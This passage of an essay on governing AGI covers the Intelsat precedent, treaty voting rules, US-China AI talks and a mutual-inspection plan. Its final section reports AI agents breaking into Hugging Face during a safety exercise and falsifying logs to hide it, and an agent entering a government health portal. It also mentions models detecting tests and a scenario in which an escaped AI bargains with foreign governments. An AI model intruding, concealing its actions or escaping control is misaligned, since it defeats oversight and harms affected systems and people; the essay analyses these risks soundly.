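Several states could also share one project. Christiano expected control of a winning coalition to be widely spread, but Kokotajlo replied that a coalition can contain billions of people while only a few of them direct its AI. The project Aschenbrenner describes, for example, would have a few hundred researchers, and even fewer people would decide what they built.

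In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that perfectly obedient AI would not solve this problem, because whoever it obeyed might be able to take over the country. He ranks concentrated power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control and ahead of a world war.

*AGI and World Government*, a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers an even larger concentration of power. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice, even if nobody planned it. The rules for a shared project would then matter about as much as a constitution.

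#### Intelsat as a model

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar examine Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. They think it may be a better precedent for governing AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because they expect people to use AGI mostly for commercial purposes. They conclude that the United States and its allies both gained more from Intelsat than if the United States had acted alone.

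Votes in Intelsat depended on investment. The United States began with 61%, but important decisions also needed votes worth 12.5 percentage points from other members, so it could block these decisions but not make them alone. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill drafts a similar treaty for AI. A small group of democracies would found the project, and votes would depend on each member's stake, with 52% for the United States. The members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and divide control of its chips and model weights among themselves. He thinks most of the benefit would come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

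With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. Under Intelsat's original rule, it would also need partners with about a quarter of the remaining votes. That rule would stop a president from acting alone, but a few allies that depended on American protection might supply enough votes.

Voting rules also work only if the people who hold the weights obey them. The members could encrypt the weights and split the key so that nobody could run the model without the consent of, say, three of five governments, which would also make theft harder. But if most of the data centres were in the United States, American soldiers could seize them while the model was running. Intelsat never had this problem, because no member could use a communications satellite to overpower the others.

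MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim that a multinational project is the right approach. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of this work as unfinished and says it has no current plans to continue.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A project run by democracies would exclude China and give it good reason to build its own or attack. Any agreement that prevented a race would have to include China. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little more followed until May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Trump and Xi then agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

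Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and that their officials were to hold the next round of talks by November. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected this wording but kept using the term "artificial intelligence". According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House didn't say when the channel would open or which incidents would justify using it.

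The channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American AI escaped and broke into Chinese computers, China might mistake this for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

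In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the channel was being set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. These steps might prevent accidents and misunderstandings, but they wouldn't limit what either country builds or let one inspect the other's data centres.

### A plan for mutual transparency

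The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, wants a much stronger agreement. In *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, which the group calls Plan A, not a forecast.

Under the plan, each government regulates its own companies and lets the other check their compliance. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise the practical case for it. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, which is very little for an industry that spends about $1 trillion a year, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

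According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would still advance quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop at models about as capable as human geniuses while researchers worked out how to control anything smarter. The countries would then put millions of these models to work.

In Katzke and Futerman's terms, inspections make each country more confident that the other is holding back, so neither has to cut corners out of fear that the other is doing the same.

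#### Whether a hidden project could win

According to the plan, a hidden project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. But during a pause, it would only have to pass the level at which the others had stopped.

A hidden project would also have an advantage because it could read whatever the open projects published while sharing nothing itself. If software became three times as efficient every year, a project could match today's largest training runs with a hundredth of the chips in a little over four years. Kokotajlo's Plan A would therefore work best if compute mattered more than ideas, so it depends on something close to the view that Christiano defended against him in 2019.

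The plan allows for some of this by assuming it will be about ten years before anyone can build dangerous AI on chips that governments can't track. The inspection technology would take one or two years to develop, so a late start would use up part of that time.

#### Whether governments would sign

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections don't settle which country stays ahead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, China would see the deal as a way to hold it back.

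Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what every large data centre was doing, but not how they would decide together what to allow. This gap is serious because American and Chinese officials could look at the same test results and disagree about whether it was safe to continue.

Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks the United States should introduce serious rules at home first, because this would be easier and would make a deal more likely.

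The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the US government and industry start developing inspection technology now and build one data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time. These aims can conflict, because a larger lead gives China more reason to want an agreement but also more reason to fear what the United States could do if it broke one.

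### Why a breach matters more when there are few parties

If only large states can win, an agreement needs few members, which makes it easier to monitor and more likely to hold. Ten countries have 45 relationships to monitor, compared with one for two countries. If each member independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word in a given year, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two members and about 60% with ten. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman add that inspectors could probably tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, though this would be harder if developers could spread training across many small sites.

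But a breach by one of two giants would do far more damage than a breach by one of ten equals. If one of ten equals cheated, the others would together have nine times its compute. On October 2025 figures, the United States would start with nearly three times as much compute as everyone else combined if it broke an agreement, and China with less than a fifth as much as the rest. China would therefore take the greater risk by trusting the United States, and could reasonably demand stronger guarantees.

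Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of returning to a race to deter most cheating. This deterrent works only if the other side would discover the cheating in time to respond. If three months could decide the contest, a yearly inspection would be almost useless.

Unlimited openness could make a race worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by taking less care. Adding teams could increase the danger. Better information about one another's abilities also increased it, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. The model does not include a treaty, however, and inspections are more likely to help if the inspected countries have also agreed when to stop.

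### What stays the same

A government that takes over an AI laboratory inherits its models and the uncertainty about whether they will do what their operators intend. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward an AI for what it does and usually can't tell why it does it, so it may behave differently in a new situation. Current models can often detect when they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

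In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents based on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done, according to reports cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Government ownership would not have prevented either incident. A state project might also give its AI access to weapons and secret networks, and classification might keep out many people who could notice a problem.

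A state could be more careful than a company, since it has no customers to lose, but in a race it might be less careful. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

Rivalry between states would also give an escaped AI potential allies. Rendall and colleagues mention a scenario by the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends its code and instructions to foreign governments and promises to help them dominate the world. A government that was losing badly might accept, much as Tlaxcala accepted the Spaniards' help against the Aztecs.

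Private laboratories still do most of this work, so rules for them matter even if a state eventually wins. Limits on how they use AI to build better AI would now reduce the risk of an escape. The same rules would support an agreement between states, because the incident channel depends on companies reporting what went wrong, and Plan A depends on each government being able to regulate its own industry.

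Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition. If a government waited for a crisis and then merged the laboratories, it would have to rely on whatever methods of control the laboratories had already developed.
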